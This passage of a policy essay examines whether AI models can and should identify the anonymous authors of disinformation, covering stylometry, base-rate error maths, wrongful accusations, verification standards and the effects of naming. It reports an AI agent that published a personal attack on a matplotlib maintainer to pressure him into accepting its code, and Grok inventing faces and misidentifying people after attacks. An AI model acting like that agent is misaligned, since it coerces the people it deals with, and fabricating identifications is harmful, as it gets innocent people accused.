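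Another innocent explanation for some of the resemblance is that people who spend months reading and promoting Q might start to write like Q. Piper's friends similarly wrote enough like one another to confuse Claude. Cafiero and Camps removed quotations where they could, but that wouldn't remove habits people had picked up.

Still, the case against Furber and Watkins is stronger than style alone would make it. Two teams using different groups of suspects arrived at the same names, and the style of Q's posts changed at about the time they began to appear on Watkins's site. Neither team could check its answer against login records. The evidence would justify a reporter investigating the two men further, but a model given only the stylistic results shouldn't present their authorship as fact.

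Q also suited this method because the account produced a long series of posts and the investigators had a short list of suspects who had written plenty in public. Even so, a possible change of author complicated the work. Cafiero and Camps note that collaborative writing is hard to analyse, and an influence operation may have dozens of people taking turns on the same accounts.

### Hired writers and borrowed words

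The systems that work from personal details would probably struggle with hired writers. Someone writing from a script has no reason to mention their own life, and any personal details in the posts are likely to be part of the persona.

A false persona could lead a system to identify the wrong person with high confidence. An account that poses as a retired Texan soldier with a degree from a particular college supplies plenty of detail, and a real person may fit the description. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for people who are really hiding, but think a well-calibrated system shouldn't make more wrong guesses about them, since it can abstain when it has too little information. That seems right for someone who reveals very little, but less so for an account that supplies false details. None of the experiments included invented personas.

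Copied text causes a similar problem for stylometry. If 20 accounts post the same paragraph, its style can at best reveal who wrote it, and that person may have no connection with any of the accounts. Disinformation operations also copy articles from real news sites. An analyst who doesn't first remove the copied passages might correctly identify a journalist as their author and then wrongly blame the journalist for the operation.

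Copying makes accounts easier to link, as when text from ChatGPT turned up on Rybar's channels. A model may therefore be good at grouping the accounts in a network but unable to identify who wrote for them.

The people most like the experimental subjects are lone authors with public careers, such as Alexander Muse, whom PolitiFact named as the owner of Amuse. An agent that could identify two-thirds of the Hacker News users would have had a good chance of identifying him. So AI can probably identify authors most easily when they work alone under a lasting pseudonym, whether they spread disinformation or report unsafe hospitals. The paid staff of a covert campaign are likely to be harder to identify.

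### When a machine wrote the text

Text is even harder to attribute when a chatbot generates it from instructions. A person who asks for 50 angry comments about migrants may write only a single sentence. The comments will mostly have the chatbot's style, so an investigator who compares them with a suspect's emails is mostly comparing the chatbot's style with the suspect's. Zhang and Zhang's rewritten articles started as human prose, so comments generated from a short instruction would contain even less of the operator's style.

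In 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent, whose operator was unknown, then published an article attacking him personally, apparently to pressure the project into accepting its changes.

The operator later came forward but stayed anonymous. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gave evidence about who had written the attack. The agent's posts had many signs of AI prose, such as heavy use of bold type and lists. The operator's statement rambled more and contained spelling mistakes. It also used curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones, which suggested that someone had composed it in a word processor. The agent had produced long, researched posts one after another, faster than a person could have written them.

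Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without instructions or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person had been pretending to be an AI. These are one well-informed person's estimates, made without logs of what the operator told the agent. They show that an investigator can learn a lot about how someone produced a text without learning who was behind it.

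Stylometry on the attack itself would have done little to identify the operator. The operator's later statement was a better sample, but it existed only because the operator chose to write it. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background, but decided not to publish them for fear of starting a witch hunt. AI companies' records might not have been enough either. The operator claimed to have switched between several providers' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

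The case also makes it harder to say what an author is. The operator admitted setting up the agent and leaving it running for six days after the attack, but denied asking for the article or reading it in advance. If that's true, the operator was careless, but probably no person meant to deceive readers. The article might then contain falsehoods without being disinformation. An investigator would need to know what the operator had told the agent to do, which comparing writing styles can't reveal.

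### A test on real operations

None of these experiments measured how often an AI system can name the people behind real influence operations. Researchers could measure this by testing systems on operations whose staff have since been identified by a court or from a leaked payroll or a platform's records. The US charges against 34 Chinese police officers in 2023 might provide some of the test cases.

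In a test, the system should see only what an outsider could have seen before the culprits were exposed. Otherwise it may find the news story that named them, or have learned their names in training. The safest cases would be those a platform has solved but never published. Meta or OpenAI could let an outside evaluator run the test on their premises and release only the scores, so that the test didn't expose anyone.

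Some of the operations should have writers who left no public trace, so that the correct answer is to name nobody. The test should also include invented personas whose details happen to fit a real person, and volunteers who write honestly about the same subjects under pseudonyms. Human investigators should get the same material and time.

A single overall score would hide which kinds of identification the system gets right. The evaluator should record separately whether the system linked the right accounts, found the right organisation and named the right person. The evaluator should also break down the results by people working alone, hired writers, shared accounts and generated text. If the system usually found the marketing firm but almost never the copywriter, a rule against naming hired staff would make little practical difference, and the dispute would mainly concern people who write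 alone.

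## How often the wrong person would be named

A system that names the right person nine times out of ten in a test can still be wrong most of the time in real use. This is because tests such as the one on Hacker News users mostly included only people the system could in principle find. The owner of a disinformation account may have no public profile or may not be on anyone's list of suspects, and then any name the system gives is wrong.

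### Why the base rate matters

The base rate is how often, before any evidence, the true author is among the candidates examined. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for its effect on precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the base rate. When the author is among the candidates, T is the rate of correct matches and F is the rate of wrong matches. N is how often the system names somebody when the author isn't among the candidates. The top of the fraction counts the correct names and the bottom counts all the names.

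A hypothetical system might have rates that sound good, such as 45 percent for T, 2 percent for F and 1 percent for N. If it examines 10,000 anonymous accounts, the results depend heavily on how many of the accounts' owners are among the candidates.

| Base rate | Owners among the candidates | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 200 | 96% |
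| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 110 | 80% |
| 1% | 100 | 45 | 101 | 31% |

The system works equally well in every row, but at a base rate of 1 percent, the true author is absent in 9,900 cases. Even if the system names someone in only 1 percent of those cases, it makes 99 false accusations, more than twice the number of correct names.

The Hacker News test couldn't measure how often the agent would name somebody when the account's owner couldn't be found, because all 338 users had findable public identities. The agent named the wrong person for 25 of them, or about 7 percent. If it also named somebody for 7 percent of the owners who couldn't be found, and only one owner in ten could be found, slightly fewer than half of its names would be right, compared with 90 percent in the test.

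The base rate depends on how the candidates were chosen. A platform whose login records point to one office starts with a high base rate. A user who pastes in a list of local activists he dislikes and asks which of them runs the polling-place account probably starts with a very low one. If the operator is in St Petersburg and poses as a Texan, a search among Texans has a base rate of zero, so any name the system gives will be wrong.

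### A better result for rare matches

Lermen and colleagues report a much more favourable result from their experiment on Reddit users whose histories they had split in two. They estimated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match among the candidates, the system would still identify at least 9 percent of those matches, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed would be correct.

The result differs from the worked example because the researchers reset the confidence cut-off for each base rate, whereas the cut-off in the example stays the same however rare true matches become. A careful investigator would demand more certainty as true matches became rarer. This can remove wrong names faster than correct ones, but the system also finds fewer people. When every user had a match, versions of the same system found 38 to 48 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision.

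The estimate for one in 10,000 is also less reliable than it looks. According to the formula, it requires N to be about one in a million, but the researchers tested only about 5,000 users who had no match. A single wrong name among those users would have cut the estimated precision to about 4 percent, so the system must have named none of them at that cut-off. That is a good result, but a system with a true error rate of three in 5,000 would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in such a test, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of its names would be correct. Lermen and colleagues note that their estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare.

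A strict cut-off can therefore protect a great many innocent people, but it is hard to establish how many without a much larger test. It protects them only if the system names no one when its confidence is low.

### How often models guess

Language models often guess when they are uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to students who guess on a hard exam, and argues that the usual ways of training and testing models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

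AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't correct. For example, a model that answers 60 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer another 20 has a rate of 50 percent.

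The leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowest, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. The firm reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

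None of these figures can substitute for N. The test measures a model's recall, whereas an agent identifying an author can search the web and check each candidate against the posts. Its questions also have known answers, so it doesn't show what a model does when the right person can't be found. And a model might decline to name an author because its developer told it to, so a refusal doesn't show that the model can detect its own uncertainty. Still, when one leading model guesses 15 times as readily as another, a developer can't assume that one model's low rate of false accusations will carry over to the next.

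### Channel3Now and the Southport rumour

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False posts soon named the suspect as "Ali Al-Shakati" and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. A website called Channel3Now published the claim, and viral posts on X quoted it. Riots followed in Southport and then in other towns and cities.

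ITV News (2024) connected the site to Farhan Asif, who lived in Lahore, Pakistan. The site was registered anonymously, but it shared an advertising account with two other sites, Fox3Now and Fox7Now, whose public registrations named Asif. The American broadcaster Fox had taken legal action to recover those two web addresses, and the court papers named Asif as one of the owners. The sites also had near-identical logos and layouts. Asif told ITV that he was a freelance writer and had nothing to do with the article.

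Pakistani police arrested Asif the following week on suspicion of cyberterrorism. An officer said Asif had admitted that he ran the site alone and based the article on a post from a UK-based account without checking it, according to the BBC's *Pakistan arrests man over Southport attack disinformation* (2024). The authorities dropped the case within days. The BBC's *Pakistan drops Southport attack disinformation case* (2024) reports that police had found no evidence that Asif originated the claim. Investigators told the judge that he "was found innocent", according to Dawn's *Lahore court discharges suspect in UK riots disinformation case* (2024). His lawyer said they also had no proof that he had spread misinformation intentionally, according to ABC News' *Pakistani judge acquits a man over spreading misinformation that sparked riots*.

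ITV was probably right that Asif played a large part in running the site. The mistake was to treat the person who published the rumour as the person who started it. Dawn reported that ITV had called a Pakistani man the originator of the story, though in its own article ITV claimed only that he played "a significant role" in a network of sites that promoted falsehoods.

The same confusion affected Bernadette Spofforth, a businesswoman in Britain with more than 50,000 followers. She had posted the false name with a warning about what would happen if it were true, and people accused her of being the first to post it. She told the BBC that she had seen it in another post, since deleted. Police arrested her and, she says, held her for 36 hours. They released her without charge for lack of evidence, the BBC's *No charge over spreading of Southport misinformation* (2024) reports. *The Mystery of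 “Ali Al-Shakati”*, a post on the blog Barth's Notes, points out that the police seemed interested only in whether they could build a case against Spofforth, and that the public may never learn who invented the name.

Some people blamed Russia because Channel3Now's YouTube channel contained old videos in Russian. In the BBC's *The real story of the news website accused of fuelling riots*, someone who claimed to manage the site said it had bought the channel, which used to cover car rallies, from a Russian seller. The BBC found no evidence of a link to the Russian state.

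An AI model could have found the shared advertising account and the registrations quickly, and an experiment would have scored "Asif" as a correct match for the site. But the public wanted to know who had made up the lie, and that was not Asif. Precision figures for matching accounts to owners therefore overstate the reliability of disinformation accusations, since an owner may have copied the falsehood or believed it. If Asif believed it, his article was misinformation rather than disinformation.

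### The search for the Boston bombers

People made worse mistakes long before chatbots. Three days after two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects and asked the public for help. Within hours, several Twitter users, including a former classmate of Sunil Tripathi, claimed that one suspect looked like him. Tripathi was a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month. Users of the forum site Reddit took up the idea.

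Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, traced how the accusation then spread on Twitter. For about six hours, people posted only one to three tweets a minute linking Tripathi to the bombing, most of them speculative. Shortly before 3 a.m., two users falsely claimed that the Boston police had identified him. False tweets rose from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690, and some traditional news outlets joined in. In all, the researchers counted 22,819 tweets that spread the accusation and 4,485 that corrected it.

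Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing. His body was found in a river on 23 April. Reddit's general manager said that some users' activity had "fueled online witch hunts" and that the company had apologised privately to Tripathi's family (Hern, 2013, *Reddit matures, and apologises*).

The evidence against Tripathi was that he resembled someone in a blurry picture and nobody knew where he was. Both facts fit many young men who had nothing to do with the attack. The thousands of tweets after 3 a.m. added no evidence, because they repeated the same false report about the police. An AI agent that counts web pages mentioning a name could also mistake a widespread rumour for a well-supported fact.

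The accusation stopped spreading within a few hours of the FBI naming the real bombers. Someone wrongly accused of running an anonymous account may never be cleared that way, because the authorities seldom announce who really ran it.

### Faces that AI invented

AI tools have since added a new source of error. In January 2026 a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Users on X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, to remove the agent's mask from pictures of the scene. Tuquero (2026) explains in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that Grok filled in a fictional face. Social media users then gave it the name of a Missouri gun-shop owner who happened to look like the picture.

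The man told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* had the same name, so the newspaper had to state that the agent had no known connection to the paper. Several news outlets identified a different man as the agent. Officials had said that a car dragged the agent in an earlier incident, and the details of that incident matched a federal court filing that named an officer.

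Experts quoted in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) said that AI enhancement tends to make up facial details, so the result can look clear without being accurate. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah in September 2025, PolitiFact found that when users asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's pictures of the suspect, it produced images of a different person and changed the design on his shirt. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of the altered images.

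Chatbots also give wrong names directly. After the attack on a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok misidentified a picture of the bystander who had confronted an attacker as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas. It cited CNN and other credible outlets, according to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm, lists several more news stories about false claims by Grok after the attack.

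All of these cases involve faces in breaking news, and one chatbot made most of the mistakes. They can't provide an error rate for naming authors, because nobody counted how often AI tools identified someone correctly or gave no identification. They do show that users may treat a doubtful answer as fact. In Minneapolis, Grok apparently supplied only a face, and within a few hours users had used it to accuse a real man. If a chatbot names a "possible author", some users will probably repeat the name without saying it is uncertain.

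### Planted evidence

The errors described so far were accidents. A false flag, which is evidence planted to make another person or group look responsible, is harder to guard against.

In the best-known example, which comes from hacking, malicious software disrupted computer systems during the opening of the February 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Part of the program's hidden technical data matched software used by a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that this data didn't fit the rest of the program, and concluded that someone had forged it. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

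Framing an individual could take much less skill. Suppose someone wants to blame a local teacher for the polling-place posts. He could mention her street, her school and her sister's wedding in the posts, ask a chatbot to imitate the style of her public blog, and register a website in her name. A model that builds a profile from the posts and searches for a match would find her.

A strict confidence cut-off helps prevent chance misidentifications, because few innocent people match an account on many points, but it doesn't protect the teacher, because the forger chose details that would produce a strong match. The forger could even paste draft posts into a naming tool and add clues until it gave the teacher's name. In Paleka and colleagues' small experiment, an AI agent detected planted clues, but it started with the person's real name.

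Some evidence is much harder to plant. A forger can put the teacher's name on a website, but he would have trouble logging in from her home for months or paying for adverts from her bank account. Old records are also hard to plant. Alexander Muse's blog linked to the Amuse account years before PolitiFact investigated it, so a forger would have had to plan far ahead. Platforms and banks often hold the evidence that is hardest to forge, so an AI model working from public pages depends mostly on the kinds that are easiest to fake.

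### Standards that reduce errors

Professional investigators can't eliminate these mistakes, but they have ways of catching many of them.

The most effective way to reduce wrong names is to look for independent evidence. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 percent, the system gave 45 correct names and 101 wrong ones. If a second check confirmed 80 percent of the correct names but only 5 percent of the wrong ones, 36 correct names and about five wrong ones would remain, and precision would rise from 31 percent to about 88 percent.

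Requiring two checks to agree prevents misidentification only if the checks fail for different reasons. Comparing an account's stated home town with a candidate's LinkedIn page and then their Facebook page is the same check done twice. If a forger had copied an innocent person's biographical details and writing style, a biographical check and a stylometric one would both point to that person. A payment record or a former colleague's testimony would be a better second check. A model can group its evidence by source and warn that five articles repeat one rumour, but it often can't obtain the payment record or reach the colleague.

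Investigators should also state their confidence. A model can easily produce a confidence estimate, but the estimate may not be meaningful. In their Reddit experiment, Lermen and colleagues first used the similarity between two profiles as a measure of confidence, and it was barely better than chance at separating users who had a match from users who had none. Their later methods did better, but a score tuned on cases where the author is always among the candidates will be too high when the author is often missing. A useful statement of confidence would therefore include the probability that the author is none of the candidates and the base rate assumed.

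The confidence needed depends on what will happen to the person named. Civil courts in Britain and America generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. At 80 percent precision, which may look sufficient for a civil claim, one in five of the people named is innocent. That error rate could be acceptable for a private list of leads that a reporter will check, but it would be far too high for publishing names.

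A right of reply means telling people what the investigator intends to say about them and giving them time to answer before publication. This could have cleared the Missouri gun-shop owner in a single email exchange. Replies can also mislead. Pakistani police said Asif admitted giving the BBC false information about accomplices to shift the blame. But even a false reply gives the investigator something to check. A chatbot normally gives its user a name before the person named knows anyone is asking. It could draft the questions and advise the user to send them, but it couldn't make the user wait for the answers.

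The fullest set of standards is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020. It covers investigations into war crimes and human rights abuses whose findings may end up in court. Under the protocol, investigators should work with several competing hypotheses, collect no more personal data than they need, and verify both the source and the content of what they find. When they save a web page, they should also keep its address, its source code, the time of collection and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file and used to detect any later change.

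An AI agent could follow the rules on record-keeping better than many people do, since fatigue won't make it skip saving a page or logging a step. It could also help test hypotheses. An editor might have one model argue that Asif invented the Southport rumour and another argue that he copied it, then see which case relied on guesses. Two copies of the same model may share the same blind spots, though, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had worked separately.

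Under the protocol, investigators should also be accountable for their work, and a model falls well short of that standard. A court can question an investigator about why she rejected another suspect, and an employer can dismiss her if she was careless. A model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer, as Piper found with Claude. Someone has to check the evidence and take responsibility for the name, as an editor does in a newsroom, but a person using a chatbot alone may have nobody to do this.

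## Whether naming authors reduces disinformation

The accountability argument depends on exposure having some effect. Readers might discount what the author writes, the author might stop, other people might decide not to start, or courts and governments might impose penalties. These effects don't always occur together. A named author can lose most readers' trust and keep posting to the rest, and a government can freeze the bank account of someone whose readers never hear about it.

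It's also hard to tell whether exposure caused a change. An exposed account may go quiet because an election is over. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), a paper on influence operations from the think tank SKEMA Publika, argues that measures such as reach matter only if they help estimate what would have happened without intervention. For AI models, the question is narrower still, because the dispute is mostly about what naming a person adds once people know which network, firm or government is responsible.

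### What readers do when they learn the source

The best evidence on how readers respond comes from research on labels. In *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021) showed people political posts from pseudonymous accounts. Some of the posts carried a notice that Twitter had identified the account as belonging to the Russian government. The notices made people less likely to believe and share the posts.

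Labels also seem to reduce sharing on real platforms. In August 2020 Twitter began labeling the accounts of state-affiliated media. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2022) compared almost 50,000 tweets by 30 Chinese media accounts before and after the change. Sharing fell immediately and stayed lower, especially for political content. Twitter dropped the labels in April 2023, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that engagement with Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media rose by about 70 percent over the next 90 days. Twitter had also stopped limiting these accounts' reach around that time, so removing the labels may explain only part of the rise.

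In *Counter-FIMI*, a research review for a NATO centre on strategic communications, Colley (2026) concludes more cautiously that telling people about a foreign source "may reduce its spread". All of these labels identified a government or a news outlet. This evidence supports telling readers that an account works for the Russian government, but it doesn't show that readers would react more strongly to the name of the person who runs the account, and most readers wouldn't recognise that name.

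### Whether the author stops

Naming doesn't stop everyone. Libs of TikTok gained millions of followers in the few years after *The Washington Post* named Chaya Raichik as its author, and Amuse kept posting after PolitiFact named Alexander Muse. The Habibi account did stop posting, but before Byline Times published Benjamin Tait's name, perhaps because he expected to be named. All three authors wrote about politics for readers who largely agreed with them, and some of those readers probably saw an exposé by a hostile newsroom as a reason to follow the author.

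If naming persuaded prolific authors to stop, it could reduce disinformation considerably. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, *Science*, 2024) studied 664,391 registered American voters who were active on Twitter during the 2020 election. About 0.3 percent of them, 2,107 people, shared 80 percent of the links to fake news sites. About one in twenty of the voters followed at least one of these "supersharers", who seem to have done most of their reposting by hand.

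The study supports the accountability side's argument that a few accounts matter a great deal. But the researchers found the supersharers by matching Twitter accounts to voter records, using names and locations, so most supersharers must have been using their real names or something close to them. This didn't stop them from sharing. The study also counted links without judging intent, so many supersharers may have believed what they shared.

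There is better evidence for removing accounts than for naming authors. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts, which didn't require publishing anyone's name. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, found that less misinformation circulated afterwards, though they couldn't fully separate the effects of the removals from those of the attack.

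### The prosecution of Douglass Mackey

The American case of Douglass Mackey closely resembles the polling-place example. Mackey began posting on Twitter in 2014 as "Ricky Vaughn", the name of a character in the film *Major League*. By September 2016 he had 51,000 followers. The MIT Media Lab put him on a list of the 150 most influential voices on that year's election, ahead of NBC News, according to HuffPost.

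On 1 November 2016, a week before the election, Mackey posted an image telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. He posted a Spanish version shortly after midnight and reposted a third image from another user. Someone reported the first image within an hour, but Twitter initially decided it broke no rules. The company suspended his account the next day, after news organisations had covered the story, and he soon returned with a new account.

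The Clinton campaign had already acted to protect voters without knowing who Ricky Vaughn was. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Mackey* (2025), campaign staff had seen similar images on the message board 4chan, and on 29 October they contacted the company that ran their text messages. By 2 November anyone who texted the number got an automatic reply saying that the advert had nothing to do with the campaign. About 5,000 people sent the text, and about 98 percent of them received the warning. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's tweets had tricked anyone out of voting.

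Mackey stayed anonymous until April 2018, when Paul Nehlen, a white nationalist running for Congress, posted his name online during a quarrel within the far right. To check the claim, HuffPost sent photographs of Mackey, without his name, to a filmmaker who had interviewed "Ricky Vaughn" in 2016, and the filmmaker recognised him. A former colleague of Mackey's also recognised his voice on one of Vaughn's podcasts. Mackey deleted his personal social media accounts around the time Nehlen named him. After HuffPost published its article, Twitter suspended another account, @RapinBill, which had reposted a Kremlin-run account at least 162 times. HuffPost thought @RapinBill might be Mackey's, but some far-right sources attributed it to someone else.

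Federal prosecutors charged Mackey in January 2021 with conspiring to injure citizens in the exercise of their right to vote. The jury said it couldn't agree, but the judge told it to keep deliberating, and it found him guilty on 31 March 2023. The judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. On 9 July 2025 the appeals court reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal.

The reversal depended on the word "conspiring". The law covers only agreements between two or more people, so posting the images wasn't by itself a crime under it, even if Mackey meant to stop people voting. Prosecutors cited the War Room, a private Twitter group he belonged to, where members had discussed similar images on 29 and 30 October. But the discussion consisted of 12 messages in a group that received more than 600 a day, and Mackey had posted nothing there for two weeks. He testified that he had found his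 images on 4chan and had never seen the discussion. The court held that prosecutors hadn't proved he saw those messages, let alone that he knowingly joined a plan. It did not decide whether the law covers lies about how to vote.

Nobody disputed that Mackey had posted the images, but prosecutors failed to connect him to a network. Influence operations usually present the opposite difficulty. A trial required his name, but HuffPost published it 17 months after the election, too late to help any voter. The case probably won't deter many others either, since someone who posts such a lie alone now knows that this law doesn't apply. A Washington Times editorial supporting Mackey (2025) describes him celebrating on social media.

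Another member of the War Room pleaded guilty and testified against Mackey under the pseudonym "Microchip". Prosecutors therefore held one author responsible without making his name public.

### Russian operations after exposure

Governments and reporters have repeatedly exposed some Russian operators, so there is a longer record of what they did next. The Doppelganger campaign, which started in 2022, copied the websites of outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post* and planted a false story in each copy. Its main contractors were two Moscow firms, the Social Design Agency and Structura.

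In July 2023 the EU sanctioned seven people and five organisations over the Doppelganger disinformation operation. In May 2024 the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab (2024) judged that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" it. The group also noted that every exposure costs researchers money, including legal fees, and can put them in danger, while the operators seem well funded.

In March 2024 the United States sanctioned the agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, and the head of Structura, Nikolai Tupikin, as UniPro Foodservice's *U.S. Sanctions Russians Behind 'Doppelganger' Cyber Influence Campaign* (2024) reports. Britain sanctioned both firms and some of their senior managers in October 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *U.K. Sanctions 3 Russian PR Firms, Senior Managers* (2024). Researchers found another 959 Doppelganger posts on X between 3 November and 4 December. Alliance4Europe's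 *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* argues that X was apparently breaching sanctions by leaving such posts up.

Gambashidze still ran the agency when it drew up its plans for 2026, according to *Projects 2026*, the Khodorkovsky blog's translation of a leaked planning file. The agency had also become more ambitious. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks, meant to influence AI chatbots as well as people. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, lists operations around elections in Hungary and Armenia that year and a campaign in Israel that used supposedly independent expert groups. Andrey Perla, one of the consultants who coordinated the work in Armenia, had already worked on similar operations in Europe, the United States and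 Latin America.

*The Insider* obtained hacked correspondence between the agency and the Kremlin. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, used it to describe who worked on the campaigns, including foreign ministry officials and political strategists. On 16 November 2026 the EU sanctioned 24 of the agency's employees by name. It's much too early to know whether any of them will leave the agency.

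John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who has lived in Moscow since 2016, is a similar case. *The New York Times* named him in May 2024 as a source of Russian disinformation on sites that imitated American local newspapers. *Wie John Mark Dougan Fakes für Russland verbreitet* (Faktenfackel, 2026) reports that the EU sanctioned him in December 2025 for helping Russia to influence elections. Storm-1516, the operation he is thought to have designed, continued throughout. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that it used fake news sites and manipulated videos against Germany's federal election in early 2025, and that in 2026 it tried to inflame opinion before two German state elections.

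On 10 November 2026 hackers published files from Dougan's computers. The German newsroom CORRECTIV had examined them in advance and found evidence that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, had paid for his work, according to Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*. The chats also record quarrels with his superiors. These could have had many causes, so they alone don't show that publicity ended his usefulness, although Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, calls his story a "rise and fall". Dougan had already appeared in Kremlin propaganda under his own name, so the new information was mostly about his funding and methods.

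Both operations may also answer to the same people. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, Gnida Project finds signs in a separate leak that Storm-1516 coordinated with Russia's presidential administration, which also directs the Social Design Agency. If so, the administration can replace any individual who quits.

Naming the people in charge didn't end either operation. But without that exposure, both might have grown faster or kept the same websites for years.

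### When exposure is good for business

Exposure can even help the people it is meant to stop. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 files from the Social Design Agency to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian news site Delfi. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and discussed his findings in a podcast interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

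One of the agency's spreadsheets listed 163 press reports about its work. The first sentence of a promotional video it made for the presidential administration mentioned its exposure and the name "Doppelganger", which Western researchers had given it. In some internal reports, the agency boasted about the coverage before giving any figures for its work. Rid concluded that its most important audience was its client, the Kremlin. The agency's posts reached few people, so anxious articles in the Western press were its best evidence of success.

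The files show how the agency advertised itself, but not whether the Kremlin paid more because of it. Rid found the agency's claims too poorly documented to accept as proof of anything. He still thinks journalists should expose such operations, soberly and in proportion to the risk, but that only specialists should know about some small networks. He thinks exposure helps most when it leads to the loss of domains, servers and accounts, as when the US Justice Department seized Doppelganger websites in September 2024.

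Rid objects to exaggeration, and one can publish a name without exaggerating. He thought the leak had probably embarrassed the agency in front of its funders. But if AI models made it easy for thousands of amateurs to unmask minor propagandists, contractors would have many more articles to record in their spreadsheets.

### Sanctions, prosecutions and deterrence

The strongest practical reason for identifying individuals is that most legal penalties, such as travel bans and asset freezes, require it. Colley finds growing evidence that sanctions harm operators in the short term and force them to reorganise, often less efficiently, but little evidence that sanctions deter a well-funded state. Colley explains that deterrence is hard to show because governments rarely announce that a threat changed their minds, and it is difficult to prove why something didn't happen.

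Enforcement has been patchy. According to Colley, EU DisinfoLab reported in 2026 that the Social Design Agency could still use web hosting in the Netherlands, advertising services in Ireland and software in Germany that disguises where links lead. Paternoster, Nilsson-Julien and Schumann (2026) report for Euronews that accounts linked to three people under EU sanctions still displayed tools for earning money. Several have since disappeared. The EU had publicly named these people, but platforms and suppliers still had to act on that information.

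Penalties worked better against an outlet that needed an audience. In 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT over payments of about $10 million to Tenet Media, a US company that published videos by American commentators. Tenet closed, and YouTube removed its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. The case was about concealed funding, and identifying the employees was only one part of it.

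Deterrence might work better on ordinary people than on states. South Korea tried a similar deterrent from 2007, when it required large websites to check users' identities before letting them comment. According to the Korean communications regulator, the share of comments that were malicious fell only from 13.9 percent in 2007 to 13.0 percent in 2008. Daegon Cho (2011), in *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet*, found a more noticeable reduction in abusive behaviour. Fewer people took part in discussions at first, but participation later recovered.

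Users could still post under nicknames, so the Korean rule tested whether people behave better when the authorities can trace them, not when they are publicly named. The studies also measured insults and swearing, which people may give up more easily than profitable lies. Collecting everyone's identity also created a risk of data theft, and in 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it had seen no clear reduction in illegal posts.

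### Showing a country instead of a name

In November 2025, X began displaying accounts' countries, a milder kind of disclosure than naming authors. Within hours, users found popular accounts with patriotic American names that seemed to be run from abroad. X placed MAGA NATION, which had almost 400,000 followers, in Eastern Europe, and an Ivanka Trump fan account with about a million followers in Nigeria.

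This feature helps readers without revealing the account owner's legal name. Someone who follows an account because it claims to speak for American patriots learns that the claim is doubtful. A similar feature on Facebook would have helped followers of the Britain Today page.

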